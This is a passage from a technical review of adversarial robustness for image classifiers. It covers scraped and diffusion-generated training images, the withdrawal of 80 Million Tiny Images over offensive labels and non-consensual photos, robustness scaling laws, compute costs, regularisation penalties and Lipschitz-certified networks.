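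They could not easily have tested more images, because the collection of 79 million contained few relevant ones beyond the first half million, especially if each class was to have an equal share. Uesato and colleagues found a similar shortage. After they kept only images whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class, two million remained, of which a million were filed under dogs and about 50,000 under deer or frogs.

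This shortage may explain the last row of the table, where 500,000 images gave worse results than 200,000. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of images that did not resemble CIFAR-10. They also had to repeat some images to fill the smaller classes, so the set contained fewer than 500,000 different ones. Carmon and colleagues gained from a set of the same nominal size, and their selection classifier had the advantage of an eleventh class for irrelevant pictures. Uesato and colleagues ranked images with an ordinary ten-class classifier, which has to divide its probability among the ten classes even when the picture belongs to none of them. But selection can't explain the whole difference, because the two groups also used different networks, losses and training settings, and Uesato and colleagues' networks struggled to fit even the training images.

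Carmon and colleagues isolated the effect of relevance better by keeping the total at 500,000 images and replacing part of their selection with random images from the same collection. Robust accuracy was close to that of the full selection when 80% of the selected images remained. The gain was still noticeable at 50%, but negligible with random images alone. Noise-based training for certified accuracy was more sensitive to irrelevant images, and did worse than with no extra images when 20% or fewer of them were relevant.

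Moderate numbers of irrelevant images therefore waste computing time but do little harm to adversarial training. Even relevant images from another source help less than images from the original dataset. When Uesato and colleagues repeated their 4,000-label experiment with 32,000 unlabelled images from the scraped collection instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 5.5 points to 48.6%. Automatic selection did not fully replace the manual checks used to build CIFAR-10.

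### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The half million images took little work to obtain because they came from an existing collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, which had itself taken little work because nobody had checked its contents. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman created it in 2006. Their software entered nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, into image search engines and saved each result at 32 by 32 pixels under the noun used to search for it. Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* gives the number of nouns as more than 53,000, while Uesato and colleagues give 75,062 search words. Uesato and colleagues chose the collection because it had required no human filtering, which made it a realistic test of uncurated data.

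WordNet includes slurs because it records the words people use. The collection process used each noun as a label for photographs, so slurs became descriptions of what the photographs showed. A search engine might return a picture for a slur because somebody had used the word on the same web page. Nobody checked the list of nouns for words that should not describe anyone, or checked the pictures that came back.

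In 2020 Vinay Prabhu, of the privacy company UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, published an analysis of the collection's contents. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 images labelled with a racist slur for Black people, labels such as "child molester", and photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent. Prabhu and Birhane also objected to collecting millions of pictures of people who had never agreed to it, a problem that better labels would not fix.

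Torralba told The Register that the laboratory had not known about this material and should have screened the images manually. But the creators wrote in a formal statement, reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), that the collection was so large and its pictures so small that manual inspection, "even if feasible, will not guarantee that offensive images can be completely removed". They withdrew the dataset permanently and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

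At one image per second for eight hours a day, one person would take about 11 working years to look through all 79.3 million images in the collection. The half million that Carmon and colleagues selected would take about three and a half weeks. Looking through those half million would be little work compared with designing and training the networks, though some pictures would still be too small to judge.

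Carmon and colleagues ignored the search words and gave every image one of ten harmless pseudo-labels, so the worst labels never entered robust self-training. Their classifier also favoured pictures that looked like animals or vehicles, because it selected for resemblance to CIFAR-10. But it could not identify a photograph as offensive or private, and Carmon and colleagues describe no separate check for such images.

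The images researchers had already taken from the original collection survived its deletion. Carmon and colleagues had published their selection alongside their code, Uesato and colleagues had published theirs, and Rice and colleagues had trained on a downloaded copy before the withdrawal. CIFAR-10, which also came from the collection, is still a standard benchmark, but people had checked its images and labels.

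Since the withdrawal, researchers who follow the creators' request cannot repeat the experiments with the half million images, and have to find or generate others before they can compare methods like for like. RobustBench's extra-data column does not show whether other researchers may still use a model's extra images.

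## CIFAR-10 with generated images

After the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, researchers needed another source of extra images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used a generative model, trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, to produce new images that resembled them. The best earlier network trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and half a million scraped images had raised this to 65.87%. Using generated images instead of scraped ones raised it to 66.10%. These figures, like the later ones for CIFAR-10, are for a budget of 8/255 and come from AutoAttack, in some cases combined with MultiTargeted.

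### Generating, labelling and mixing

The method is robust self-training with a generator in place of the scraped collection. Gowal and colleagues train both the generator and the ordinary classifier on the original images, and usually draw 100,000 new images per class for the classifier to label. The final network trains on both sets with the loss

α · (average worst-case loss on originals) + (1 − α) · (average worst-case loss on generated images)

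The number α is the share of original images in each batch. If α is 1, the method is ordinary adversarial training, and if α is 0, the network trains only on generated images.

Their best generator was DDPM, an early diffusion model. A diffusion model learns by removing noise from real images. During its training, an original image x₀ becomes

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · noise

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. A network learns to estimate the noise from xₜ and t. To produce a new image, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what the network estimates to be noise.

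### Why even blurry images can help

Gowal and colleagues prove that generated images can work as well as unlimited real ones under idealised conditions. The ordinary classifier must label every realistic image correctly. If the network's size is limited, the generator must also produce each kind of image as often as it occurs in reality.

The generator can be worse if the network has unlimited size, but it must still meet two conditions. It must have some chance, however small, of producing every kind of realistic image. It must also never produce an unrealistic image that is within the perturbation budget of a realistic one but has a different pseudo-label, because the network would then learn conflicting labels for nearly identical images. A large enough network can learn the realistic images even when they are rare among many useless ones, whereas a small network wastes much of its capacity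 on the useless images.

No actual generator meets these conditions, but they suggest that even a crude one could help. Gowal and colleagues tested this by fitting a normal distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class and drawing a million images from these distributions. The images were extremely blurry, yet training with them raised the robust accuracy of a 28-layer network by 0.93 points, from 54.44% to 55.37%. Some of this small gain may be luck, because the accuracy of ten networks trained without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, and the 0.93 comes from the best of several mixtures of original and generated images. That mixture had 80% originals in each batch. The benefit disappeared when originals made up less than half of the batch.

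The first condition was also stricter than necessary. With pseudo-labels from a classifier that was only 74.5% accurate, the 28-layer network trained with DDPM images still reached a robust accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 60.7% when the classifier was 95.7% accurate.

### Which generators help

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A standard image network called Inception turns every image into a list of features. If m₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of these features for real images, and m₂ and C₂ are those for generated ones, then

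FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance, so lower is better.

Gowal and colleagues compared five generators, each supplying a million images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 learn to produce images that a second network, trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, classifies as real. VDVAE learns to compress images and reconstruct them. For each generated image, Gowal and colleagues also found the nearest neighbour among equal numbers of training images, test images and other generated images. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would come from each group.

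| Source of extra images | FID | Nearest neighbour is also generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution | 117.6 | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 41.5% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM but improved robustness less, so FID is not a complete guide to how useful generated images are for training. For example, it cannot detect copying, because a generator that repeated the training images would score close to zero, the best possible FID. Gowal and colleagues found signs of slight memorisation in StyleGAN2's images.

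Generated images can also lack variety. A network trained only on BigGAN images had a robust accuracy of about 95% on new BigGAN images but only 43.3% on the CIFAR-10 test set. When trained only on DDPM images, the same network had a robust accuracy of about 64% on new DDPM images and 58.4% on the test set, which is four points higher than when it was trained only on the original images.

In an earlier paper by the same group, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tracked robust accuracy throughout training for three of these generators. Only DDPM images prevented robust overfitting, and they raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points, compared with 1.55 for BigGAN and 1.07 for VDVAE. Half a million scraped images helped more than a million DDPM images, bringing the same network to 63.05%.

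Rebuffi and colleagues achieved part of the gain from DDPM without a generator by averaging the network's weights over recent training steps and using CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another. This raised the 28-layer network's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 57.50%. Rice and colleagues had found no benefit in similar techniques, but they had not averaged the weights. With DDPM images, CutMix did not improve the 28-layer network's robust accuracy, and it raised a 70-layer network's only from 63.58% to 64.20%.

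The final increase to 66.10% required 100 million DDPM images and five times as many training steps. Gowal and colleagues therefore matched the earlier result from scraped images by using 200 times as many generated ones. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 66.56% with the scraped images and CutMix, so in 2021 generated images worked about as well as scraped ones, but no better.

The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, which has far more training images. At a budget of 4/255, five million generated images raised the accuracy of a 152-layer network from 44.44% to 45.30%. For a 50-layer network, the difference was 0.18 points.

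### Better diffusion models

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model with an FID of 1.8 on CIFAR-10. A million EDM images gave the 28-layer network a robust accuracy of 63.35%, practically the same as the 63.38% that Gowal and colleagues obtained with 100 million DDPM images and much longer training.

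Wang and colleagues also deliberately lowered image quality by giving EDM fewer denoising steps. Increasing the number of steps from five to ten improved the FID from 35.5 to 2.5 and the robust accuracy from 57.8% to 62.8%. Their preferred version of EDM generates images of a requested class, so the images need no pseudo-labels, although the model learned the classes from the original CIFAR-10 labels.

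They then varied the number of images for the 28-layer network:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy | Fall by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 9.1 points |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 5.4 points |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | none |
| 1 million | 63.4% | none |
| 5 million | 64.1% | none |
| 50 million | 64.5% | less than 0.1 points |

Half a million generated images now did almost as well as the half million scraped ones, which had given a network of the same size 63.05%. Increasing the number of generated images a hundredfold, to 50 million, added less than two percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited size, but the training was also too short to use the larger sets. It ran for 400 passes of 50,000 images each, and 70% of every batch was generated, so it used at most 14 million generated images and left at least 36 million of the 50 million unused.

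Longer training with larger batches made better use of the generated images. The 28-layer network reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million images and 2,400 passes. With 50 million images, the 70-layer network reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. CutMix no longer helped, and it slightly lowered robust accuracy in a test with a million EDM images.

### What "no extra data" leaves out

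Although these networks count as using no extra data, the generator has to learn from real images, and how many it learns from makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues showed this with TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, all taken from ImageNet. The 28-layer network had a robust accuracy of 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with a million images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet, and 31.30% with a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet.

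The two experiments mixed original and generated images in different proportions, but the larger supply of real images probably explains most of the difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second generator used outside data. Someone who downloads a generator might not know what data it was trained on, so Rebuffi and colleagues asked the creators of two generators to confirm that they had trained them only on CIFAR-10.

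The claim that training uses no outside images is true for CIFAR-10. All of the generator's information about cats or ships comes from its 50,000 training pictures and its design. It helps by producing plausible variations that would otherwise be missing from the classifier's training data. It also benefits from the manual work that went into CIFAR-10, because it imitates images that people had already checked. In a field without such a collection, developers would first have to obtain images to train the generator, and they would face the same problems of curation, privacy and ownership.

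### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated how far larger networks and more generated images could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images, showing each image about once. The images came from three diffusion models, some running with fewer steps than usual, and their FID ranged from 1.65 to 35.5. A formula fitted to the results predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

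L = A / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A is 6.69. The other two quantities depend on image quality:

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Worse images increase E′ and reduce B′, so the minimum loss is higher and adding images lowers the loss by less.

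Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to plan a network with 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million generated images, of which 300 million were different, plus one original for every seven generated. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. They convert losses to accuracies with a fitted straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L, which gives about 74%. The network's measured robust accuracy was 73.71%, a record in 2024. (The line predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.)

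By these numbers, more data also helps slowly. Halving the second term would take about 20 times as many images and raise accuracy by less than three points. The largest term, 0.56, depends only on image quality.

Image quality also affects how best to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more images. With poorer images (FID 35.5), the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of the budget and the best number of images as the 0.27 power. Ten times the computing should therefore go to a network 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as many images. With better images (FID 1.76), the powers were 0.56 and 0.43, so the same increase should go to a network 3.6 times as large, trained on 2.7 times as many images.

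According to these calculations, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their number of images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more images, using the same total compute, and reached 71.59%, compared with Wang and colleagues' 70.69%. They trained another network on 300 million generated images, using each once and no original images, and it reached 71.7%.

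### The computing bill

Adversarial training of this kind takes about nine times as much computing per step as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues explain this figure by measuring computing in forward passes, each of which calculates the network's output once for a batch of images. An ordinary step is equivalent to about three forward passes, because it includes one forward pass and one backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computing.

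An attack with ten PGD steps needs ten forward passes, at one unit of compute each, and ten backward passes. These backward passes take only about one unit each because they calculate how to change the image and not the weights. One more forward pass gives the output for the unaltered images, so the attack takes 21 units. The TRADES loss then needs two forward passes and a backward pass through both versions of each image, which adds six. The total is 27 units, or nine times the compute of ordinary training.

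Generating the images takes extra computation, but often less than training on them. Wang and colleagues generated five million images in about 11 hours on four A100 graphics processors, so 50 million would take about 440 processor-hours. Training the 70-layer network for 2,000 passes, at just under ten minutes per pass on eight processors, takes about 2,650 processor-hours, or six times as many. Neither figure includes training the generator. Older diffusion models were slower. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) estimate in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* that generating the 100 million DDPM images would take more than 99 processor-days on older hardware.

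### Choosing and guiding the images

One way to reduce the training set is to keep only the best images. For their sets of one million, Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier recognised with the most confidence. This didn't reduce the computation needed to generate images. With the same amount of training, using all five million gave a slightly higher robust accuracy, 64.05% instead of 63.35%. They did not report a comparison with a million randomly chosen images, so it is unclear how much the selection helped.

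Ouyang and colleagues instead try to make each generated image more useful. They start from the two-class problem with normally distributed noise and ask which class means the generated inputs should have. For clean accuracy, the best choice is a multiple of the real mean μ. For robust accuracy, if every entry of μ is larger than ε, it is a multiple of the vector obtained by subtracting ε from every entry of μ.

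Suppose two features have means of 1 and 0.3, and ε is 0.25. An attacker can reduce these means to 0.75 and 0.05. The generated inputs should therefore have means in the ratio 15 to 1, rather than the real ratio of about 3 to 1, so that almost all the information about the class is in the first feature. Moving the two generated classes farther apart also lowers the error, because the noise then matters less.

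In this model, the best training inputs exaggerate the differences between classes, whereas FID rewards an exact match to the real inputs. Ouyang and colleagues apply the idea to diffusion models by adding a contrastive loss that pushes the features of different images apart during denoising. They report good results on image datasets, but their theorem concerns linear classifiers and cannot predict how many photographs the contrastive loss would save.

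### The predicted limit and the human study

The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect images. An FID of zero lowers E′ to 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% robust accuracy on their linear fit. With the best generator they tested, the limit is about 84%. Using the published constants, reaching 80% would take about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations on perfect images and roughly a thousand times as many on images from that generator. The record network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

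They estimate that matching people, who also scored about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images. That is roughly 700 million times the computing used for the record network, and would take 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. They conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and network designs.

The estimate of 10³⁰ is very uncertain because the target is so close to the predicted limit that a tiny change in the limit would greatly change the computing required. A second formula in the same paper has a minimum loss of 0.52, which the same straight line converts to an accuracy of about 87%. If that limit is right, no amount of computing would reach the target. Both limits are also far above the accuracies of the networks used to fit the line. An FID of zero does not guarantee an unlimited supply of new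 images either, because copies of the training set would have the same score.

To find out why a limit might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their team tried to classify the altered images and later the originals. On average, they recognised about 64% of the altered images, and their accuracy was 25% lower on these than on the originals. Assuming they would have recognised all of the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

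The language model GPT-4 also classified the altered images and got 44% right. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one horse looked like a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

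The study had only three human participants, all from the team that designed it. It also does not measure how robust people are, because the attack was aimed at the network, and an attack aimed at human vision might fool people more often. The close agreement between the predicted limit and the human score could therefore be a coincidence. But the study gives good reason to doubt that a change of 8/255 always leaves the correct label unchanged.

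The same problem can affect training, where every altered copy keeps the label of its original. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could pass for a horse or a dog after the ten-step training attack but is still labeled "horse". They suggest removing such images from training as well as from tests. If people had to identify these images, producing altered copies would no longer be fully automatic.

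## Whether regularisation reduces the need for data

A robust network's output changes little when its input changes slightly. A network can learn this from half a million extra images, but developers can also build the requirement into the training loss or the network itself. These restrictions are forms of regularisation, a general term for methods that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely.

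People often confuse two claims about what regularisation can replace. The weaker claim is that it can replace labels, because many penalties measure only how much the output changes and so don't require the correct answer. The stronger claim is that it can replace varied inputs. This would require the network to be stable and correct on photographs unlike any in its training set, even though training applied the penalty only around the photographs in that set.

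### Penalties on the slope

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the slope of the network's output. The Jacobian J(x) is a table with one entry for each pair of a class score z_c and a pixel value xᵢ. The entry J_cᵢ = ∂z_c/∂xᵢ gives the rate at which that score changes with that pixel value. For CIFAR-10, the table has 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 entries. Training minimises the average over the training images of

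L(θ, x, y) + (λ/2) · Σ J_cᵢ(x)²

where the sum covers the whole table and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The label y occurs only in the ordinary loss. For a linear classifier, the slopes are simply the weights, so the penalty is the same as weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. In a neural network the slopes vary from input to input, and the penalty reduces them only at the training images.

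Calculating the whole table of slopes takes one backward pass per class. Hoffman and colleagues instead combine the class scores in a random direction and calculate the slope of that combination, which gives the right penalty on average. Training this way took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST and at most about twice as long on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computing.

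They also trained networks on small samples of MNIST. The table shows clean accuracy.

| Training images per class | No regularisation | Jacobian penalty | Jacobian penalty, weight decay and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 49.3% | 51.7% |
| 3 | 67.0% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 84.5% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 90.4% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| All (about 6,000) | 98.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. The Jacobian penalty alone made no statistically significant difference. With ten images per class, all three methods together added three points, whereas tripling the number of images added seven. By interpolation between the rows, the three methods gave the same gain as about six extra images per class.

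The main robustness tests used all 60,000 training images, so they do not show whether the penalty could replace some of them. The penalised network withstood PGD better than an adversarially trained one, but the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline. It was trained on one-step alterations of at most 0.01, while the attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, more than twelve times as much.

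*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports a similar pattern for a Jacobian penalty applied layer by layer. The penalty improved accuracy most with 2,500 training images and less with 10,000, and augmenting the images reduced the need for a strong penalty. Regularisation and data can therefore partly replace each other, but these experiments too measured ordinary accuracy.

### Penalties on curvature

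A small slope at a training image does not guarantee a small slope nearby. Suppose the input is a single number, the loss rises with slope 1 at that input, and the classifier makes a mistake once the loss has risen by 1. If the slope stays constant, the attacker has to move the input by 1. If the slope itself increases at a rate ν, the required distance r satisfies

r + ½νr² = 1

The distance is only 0.5 with ν = 4 and 1/3 with ν = 12. The slope at the starting point is the same in all three cases, so a penalty on that slope would also be the same.

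Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature. They took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and trained it for 20 more passes on adversarial examples. The loss became much less curved around test images, and robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 0.2% to 56.9%. To find out whether low curvature caused the improvement, they trained networks without adversarial examples but with the penalty

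(1/h²) · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, z is a direction in which the loss curves strongly, and h is the distance over which to compare the gradients. The penalty is zero if the gradient does not change over that distance.

At a budget of 8/255, the penalty raised the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network from 0% to 36.3% under a 20-step attack, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. For a larger network, the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call these results comparable. The results are good evidence that curvature matters, but they are no evidence that the penalty makes better use of scarce images, because it gave less robustness than adversarial training on the same dataset.

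*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) penalises any departure from a straight line within the perturbation budget. Training searches for the change δ at which a straight-line prediction of the loss is most wrong, and then minimises

ℓ(x) + λ · |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)| + μ · |δ·∇ℓ(x)|

The μ term is the change in loss that the linear approximation predicts, and the λ term is the error in that prediction. If both are small, the loss cannot rise much anywhere within the perturbation budget. The search takes far fewer steps than adversarial training needs, which reduces computing time but not the number of images required. Both this method and the curvature penalty use the loss, which depends on a label, so applying either to an unlabelled photograph would require a pseudo-label.

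Developers can also reduce curvature by changing the activation functions, the simple non-linear functions inside a network. According to *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues had not achieved this with standard regularisation. However, preventing this late decline in robustness achieves less than replacing the extra images would, because the scraped images also gave better results than early stopping.

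### Noise in place of photographs

Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* that networks are vulnerable because training data leave most of the space of possible inputs empty, so nothing determines where the decision boundary runs there. To fill that space without collecting new images, they add random noise to the training images and penalise steep slopes at the resulting points as well as at the originals. They tested the penalty with and without these extra inputs.

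Paknezhad and colleagues added noisy copies of training images to training with a Jacobian penalty. The noise in every pixel value had a standard deviation three times the average distance between two whole training images, which left nothing recognisable of the original. The copies still increased the average distance to the decision boundary, relative to the size of the input, by 12% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but each pass through the data took about twice as long. Adding noise inside the network instead increased the distance by 24% and 64% respectively, without any extra inputs.

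They also trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 labelled CIFAR-10 images per class, using a simpler slope penalty and one unlabelled input for each labelled image. Networks given noise as the unlabelled inputs were only slightly less robust than those given real pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. This is the most direct evidence that a penalty can replace varied inputs, but it is weak. The networks received at most 5,120 extra pictures, about a hundredth as many as Carmon and colleagues used, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal an advantage of real pictures. The robust accuracies also count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, which hides any difference in clean accuracy.

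### Virtual adversarial training

Whether regularisation can replace labels is easier to test, because researchers can remove labels while keeping the images. Virtual adversarial training applies much the same penalty as TRADES to both labelled and unlabelled inputs. It is called "virtual" because the network's own prediction replaces the label. The method works well for ordinary training with few labels, so Carmon and colleagues adapted it to robust training and compared it with robust self-training. Virtual adversarial training improved only slightly on robust training with labelled images alone, and robust self-training was three to six points more accurate.

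The network still needs labels to learn which answer to keep, because the penalty does not determine that, but relatively few are enough. Carmon and colleagues found that training with 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the scraped images gave higher robust accuracy than training on all 50,000 labelled images. (The classifier that selected the scraped images had learned from all the labels, so the method really needed somewhat more than 8,000.) Most labels can therefore be replaced, but in this experiment that took ten times as many images. When Carmon and colleagues used only the labelled images, covering parts of them or applying automatically chosen transformations hardly improved robust accuracy.

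### What a Lipschitz bound proves

Some networks are stable by design. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, so its output never changes more than K times as fast as its input. Suppose the input is a single number x, the classifier answers "cat" if f(x) is positive and "dog" if it is negative, and K is 1. If the score at x = 0.7 is 0.3, it cannot reach zero until the input has moved by at least 0.3. Every input between 0.4 and 1.0 therefore gets the answer "cat". In general, no change smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter the answer, and this is the certified radius. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the lead of the top score over each of the others.

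The proof needs no training data and holds at inputs the network has never seen, but it only proves that the answer is stable. Suppose f(x) = x − 0.4, which fits a training set containing one cat at 0.7 and one dog at 0.1, but in reality everything above 0.2 is a cat. The classifier then calls a cat at 0.3 a dog, and the bound certifies that wrong answer for every input between 0.2 and 0.4. Making the function smoother would not correct the mistake, but a training example near 0.3 could.

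Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) points out, so researchers multiply the constants of the layers to get an upper bound, which can be very loose. For example, a first layer might turn x into the pair (3x, x), and a second layer might subtract twice the second number and 0.4 from the first. The result is x − 0.4 again, with a true constant of 1. But the layers have constants of √10 and √5, whose product is about 7.1, so the certified radius at x = 0.7 shrinks from 0.3 to 0.04.

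Many certified networks avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Each layer then has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. The constraint makes training harder, and until recently these networks were small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a computationally efficient way to update the matrices while keeping them orthogonal, and trained networks with up to two billion weights.

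### Certified networks with generated images

If designed-in stability removed the need for varied inputs, extra images would do little for these networks. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added between one and ten million generated CIFAR-10 images to the training of four certified architectures, and all four improved. At an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, the certified accuracy of the largest version of one architecture, LOT, rose from 64.4% to 69.1%. (This budget is small. Spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, it allows a change of less than one brightness step in each.)

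With generated images, LOT's certified radii stayed about the same. The gain came from classifying more new images correctly, as clean accuracy rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. The Lipschitz bound had already limited how fast the output could change, but it could not address accuracy on new images, which the generated images improved. In SortNet, another architecture, the radii grew.

Using more than a million generated images hardly mattered, but training for longer did. Tripling the number of passes raised LOT's certified accuracy from 67.5% to 69.1% with five million generated images, but left it at about 64.5% without any.

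The gains were larger for LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues trained the same 256-million-weight network on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images, and a smaller one without them:

| ℓ2 budget | 64 million weights, no generated images | 256 million weights, no generated images | 256 million weights, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 81.5% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| 36/255 | 71.2% | 73.2% | 79.2% |
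| 72/255 | 59.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| 108/255 | 45.9% | 43.3% | 54.9% |

Without generated images, the larger network was more accurate on clean images but less robust at the two larger perturbation budgets. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting on a small dataset. Altstidl and colleagues found no robust overfitting in their certified networks, but they compared the best and final stages of a single training run, whereas Hu and colleagues compared networks of different sizes.

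The generated images came from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Hu and colleagues quote a certified accuracy at 36/255 of 69.8% for that paper's 83-million-weight network trained without generated images, and 78.1% for a network of the same size, and apparently the same design, trained with them. Both figures are second-hand, from a 2025 paper that introduced a competing network, BRONet.

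On ImageNet, a larger network could make up for the lack of generated images. BRONet, with 86 million weights, had a certified accuracy of 37.6% without them and 40.7% with them. LipNeXt, with two billion weights, reached 41.2% without them. Its advantage came from its size and design, but ImageNet also gave it far more real photographs to learn from than CIFAR-10 would have.

### Dropout or more images

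Altstidl and colleagues came closest to testing regularisation directly against data by training SortNet with and without dropout. The table shows certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 after 3,000 passes, using the best result from the three sizes of generated set.

| | CIFAR-10 only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 37.4% | 41.7% |
| With dropout | 39.7% | 41.3% |

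On CIFAR-10 alone, dropout added 2.3 points, about half of what the generated images added without dropout. Once the images were added, dropout no longer helped. Regularisation therefore provided only part of the benefit of extra images here. The size of the images' remaining advantage is uncertain because, according to Altstidl and colleagues, a different random seed or another small change can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. Dropout is also a general regulariser, so a penalty aimed at robustness might replace more images.

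The evidence is therefore much stronger that regularisation can replace labels than that it can replace varied inputs. There appears to be no like-for-like comparison of the Jacobian, curvature and local-linearity penalties with extra images. Such a comparison would involve training the same network with and without each penalty on, for example, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 real images, and testing every version with AutoAttack. The papers that proposed these penalties predate AutoAttack, so even their results on full datasets may overstate the robustness gained.

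## Adversarial training on a billion web images

Carmon and colleagues could find only about half a million images relevant to CIFAR-10 in a collection of 79 million. Much larger collections of captioned web images have appeared since, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used one with 1.3 billion images for adversarial training. Their largest network had a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network. (Zeyu Wang, who led this work, is not the Wang whose group trained CIFAR-10 networks on EDM images.)

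### Smaller images and weaker attacks

AdvXL, a method from Wang, Li and colleagues, saves compute by pre-training for a long time on small images with weak attacks, then fine-tuning briefly on larger images with stronger attacks.

The networks are vision transformers, or ViTs, which divide an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Shrinking it to 112 by 112 leaves 49 patches and cuts the computing to about a quarter. On ImageNet, this lowered the robust accuracy of ViT-B, the smallest network, from 54.5% to 52.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. Keeping a quarter of the patches from the full-size image saved as much computing but lowered accuracy further under the same attack, to 49.3% if the patches formed one block and 46.5% if they were chosen at random.

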